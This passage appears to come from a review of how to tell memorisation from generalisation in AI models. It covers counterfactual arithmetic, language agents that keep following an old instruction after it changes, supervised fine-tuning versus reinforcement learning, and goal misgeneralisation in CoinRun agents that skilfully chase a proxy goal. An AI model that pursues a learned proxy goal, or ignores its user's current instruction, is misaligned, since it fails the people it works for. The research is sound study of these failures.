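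Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one too, which suggests that some skill carried over. But as the numbers GPT-4 had to add got longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which is consistent with memorisation helping in base 10. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap, but it remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

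Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023, and nobody seems to have published GSM-Symbolic scores for the leading models of 2026, so both results are best read as evidence about earlier models.

### Close variants and recent models

The best recent models handle close variants of easy questions well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 newly written questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and, given four chances, succeeded at least once in every family.

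Scores were lower when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be correct across repeated runs and the variants in a family. The five best models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Memorisation isn't needed to explain this fall for the best models. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. Visual perception errors also accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and misreading a picture is not the same as reciting a memorised answer. For the weakest models, a difference of 80 points shows that they could do most of the tasks sometimes but few reliably. However, the combined score doesn't separate the effect of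 rewording a question from the effect of asking it again.

### A new instruction in the same surroundings

An agent can sometimes guess its next step from the history and the latest observation in its prompt, without using the instruction. If it has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the next step is probably to put the book on the shelf, and in training that guess is usually right.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether agents still follow the instruction when it conflicts with such a guess. They took recorded attempts from ALFWorld, WebShop and the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld, stopped each one partway through, and changed only the instruction, so that the next recorded action became wrong. For example, if the recorded action was to select a blue product and the new instruction asks for a red one, an agent that selects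 blue is still following the old task. They replayed each of the 458 cases in its environment and confirmed that an agent could still complete the new task from that point.

The researchers fine-tuned seven open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on demonstrations from each environment. For four of these models, the table gives the percentage of responses that repeated the old action before and after fine-tuning.

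| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |

The average rate across all seven models and three environments rose from 2.7% to 19.3%, and the rate fell in only one of the 21 model-environment combinations.

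Some of this rise may have a cause other than memorisation, because an untrained model that acts clumsily or writes its actions in the wrong format will seldom repeat the recorded action, whatever its instruction. After 20 of the 800 training steps, when the models had probably picked up the format, the average was only 5.3%, so most of the increase came later. A fuller test would also compare how often each model chooses the recorded action under the original instruction, which should happen more often as the model gets better at household chores.

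Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations in which every response began by restating the task, but the repeated actions still became more common during training. In one case, the model wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Much stronger models also act without a usable instruction. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask the user a question. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 94.6% in WebShop and 36.7% in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, it did so 99.7% of the time when the history suggested an obvious next step, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

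That experiment is weaker evidence of memorisation. The instruction "xxxx" contains no requirement to violate, and continuing an apparent plan can be a sensible guess. The test with replaced instructions did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't show that this model would ignore a clear new task.

However, the agent sometimes fails to ask for information that it needs. When Liu and colleagues removed part of the instruction in ScienceWorld, such as the rule for which box an object belongs in, the agent's success rate fell from 84% to 52%, although it could have asked for the missing part. It never asked in 59 of the 62 episodes that it had completed with the full instruction but now failed.

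### From a lower score to memorisation

When a model does well on the original tasks but worse on altered ones that require the same ability, researchers usually conclude that part of its original score depended on the features that changed. This conclusion follows only if the altered tasks are equally hard, the model can tell what they require, and the scoring does not itself contribute to the difference.

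Wu and colleagues concede that the familiar and altered versions of a task cannot always be made equally difficult, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. For example, base 11 needs one more digit symbol than base 10, and numbers tend to be longer in base 9 than in base 10. A musician looking for a note of a familiar tune in a new key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step.

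The scores in other bases help to answer this objection. If base 9 were harder because its numbers are longer, base 8 should be harder still, and if base 11 were harder because of its extra digits, base 16 should be much harder. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, so familiarity must explain at least part of the gap. Where no such comparison exists, researchers can train a second model on the altered tasks to see what score is attainable, or use a reference group, as in the comparison of old and new tests. Liu and colleagues' replays are a more basic control, since they show that the new task is possible but not that it is as easy as the old one.

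A model may fail because it has misunderstood the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added *comprehension checks*, much simpler questions that depend on the same rule. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse on the full tasks.

The drawing task shows how large the difference between understanding an instruction and carrying it out can be. Wu and colleagues asked for code that draws an object upside down, with a line added at what would normally be the top. In their examples, GPT-4 put the line in the right place, which showed that it had understood the instruction, but it drew a house and a penguin the right way up. Weaker models often failed comprehension checks like this one, so a low score from them on the altered task is harder to interpret.

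Because of noise in a model's answers, a score that requires several correct answers will be lower than a score that requires one. If researchers apply the stricter rule only to the variants, they will find a drop that the changes did not cause. They can control for this by asking the original question as many times as there are variants. Suppose a model answers all four repeats of the original wording correctly for 89% of questions. If it also answers four different wordings correctly for 89% of questions, rewording makes no difference, but if that figure is 75%, rewording has lowered the score.

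The choice of original tasks can also make scores appear to fall on the variants. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and researchers build variants of the 80 it happened to solve. Its score on those 80 is 100% by construction, but on a second attempt it would solve about 64 of them, or 80%. It would also score about 80% on equally hard variants, which would look like a 20-point loss. Scoring the originals again on fresh attempts removes this error. Kelly and colleagues selected in the opposite direction, keeping only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so comparing those questions with their variants could make the variants look too easy.

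A model's good score on variants does not prove transfer either, because the variants may also appear in its training data. The web contains plenty of base-8 arithmetic, and Chess960, an established form of chess, includes a starting position with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues point out that models may have seen some of their altered conditions in training, so the gap for truly new conditions could be larger than the one they measured.

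### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers have used altered rules to compare training methods. In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) first applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

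One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the rule each time. With a king, a six and two fours, the training rule allows 10 + 6 + 4 + 4. That sum is wrong under the test rule, where one solution is (13 − 6) × 4 − 4.

The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. Chu and colleagues trained the model with compass directions such as "northwest" and tested it with relative ones such as "slightly left". They also ran two tests that kept the rules the same but changed the visual input. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities.

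The table gives success rates on the altered tasks. For the card game, the rate is the percentage of games solved. For the change of directions, it is the percentage of single steps taken correctly, and for the change of city, it is the percentage of routes completed.

| What changed | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
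| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Type of direction, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Type of direction, streets shown in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The difficulty of the altered tasks does not explain the difference between the two methods, because both began from the same model and were tested on the same tasks. Compared with the model's starting scores, performance rose on every altered task after reinforcement learning and fell on all of them after further fine-tuning.

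Reinforcement learning raised the score under the new card values by only 3 or 4 points, and the model still failed about 85% of those games. The fall in navigation from 80.8% to 1.3% may be largely due to a habit of using the old commands. A model that kept answering "northwest" when the only valid commands were "left" and "right" would score close to zero however well it understood the route. The percentages for the change of city are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests a test of only 18 routes. If so, the model completed one fewer route after fine-tuning and eleven more after reinforcement learning.

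Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed entirely without the initial fine-tuning, because the original model's rambling answers gave the checking program nothing to reward. It also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much fine-tuning. The small planning model that reinforcement learning could not rescue in new domains fits this pattern.

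The model could revise its answer after a program checked it, and the gain from reinforcement learning also depended on how many checks were allowed. Training raised the score under the new card values by 6 points with up to ten checks, but by only half a point with one. Some of what transferred may have been skill at using feedback.

Later work looks for the cause in the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning in models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap. It also notes that fairly small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

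Liu and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the same question because they varied the data and the training objective while keeping the fine-tuning supervised. Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in 7.2% of its ALFWorld responses after training on all three environments together, compared with 14.3% after training on ALFWorld alone, with about the same amount of training per environment. In ScienceWorld and WebShop, however, training on all three lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

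A penalty for ignoring the instruction worked more broadly. For each recorded response, Liu and colleagues measured its loss, which is higher when the model finds the response less likely, under the original instruction ($L_{\text{src}}$) and under a similar but wrong one ($L_{\text{rep}}$). The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}}}$$

falls towards 1 as the instruction loses its influence on the response. Their method adds $0.3\,\max(0,\ \log\rho_0 - \log\rho)$ to the usual training loss, where $\rho_0$ is the ratio before training, so the model pays a cost whenever the instruction matters less than it did at the start.

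They then tested the models on types of task and categories of product absent from training. The penalty raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Liu and colleagues picked the wrong instruction at random instead of choosing a similar one, success was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded response was so unlikely under an unrelated instruction that the model learned nothing from the comparison.

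Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's rate of repeating the old action from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 21.1% and 8.6%. Fine-tuning led to the higher rate in ALFWorld and reinforcement learning did in WebShop, although the two kinds of training differed in length and settings. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that one method memorises and the other generalises. Chu and colleagues' results come from one model, two environments and narrow training data.

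### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A lower score on altered tasks does not show which part of an agent's behaviour failed to transfer. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

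Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. They contrast this with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. By the definitions above, the agents' skill at crossing a level was transferable, but their choice of destination depended on where the coin had been in training.

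The reward can't distinguish the two failures, and it can hide them by making them look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and continued to the right after passing it. Its small advantage probably came from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

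Training on more levels of the same kind had closed the generalisation gap in the original game, but it would not have helped here. The coin was on the right in every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agents were heading for the end wall, since the coin had always been next to it. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so two components within the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

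Whether the learned goal is wrong depends on what the designers intended. In another experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Their training was consistent with either colour or shape being the goal.

Varying a feature in training can stop agents from relying on it. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, far fewer agents ran past the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the target was always near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the region where it could appear before agents stopped relying on its location.

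They also proposed a method for distinguishing the two failures using only the agent's path. It compares how probable the path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed set of moves with no goal. In a small grid world, the method put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for an agent that went to the target's old position and 6.7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

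For a language-model agent, an easier approach is to record which wrong action it takes. Ministral-8B repeated the old action in 55% of its ALFWorld responses. That action fits the room and the history but serves the previous task, much as the CoinRun agents ran skilfully to the wrong place. The Qwen3-8B trained on three environments is harder to diagnose. In ALFWorld, 7.2% of its responses repeated the old action and 13.3% matched a checked next step towards the new task. The remaining 79.5% could include other useful steps as well as mistakes, and sorting them would require replaying them too.
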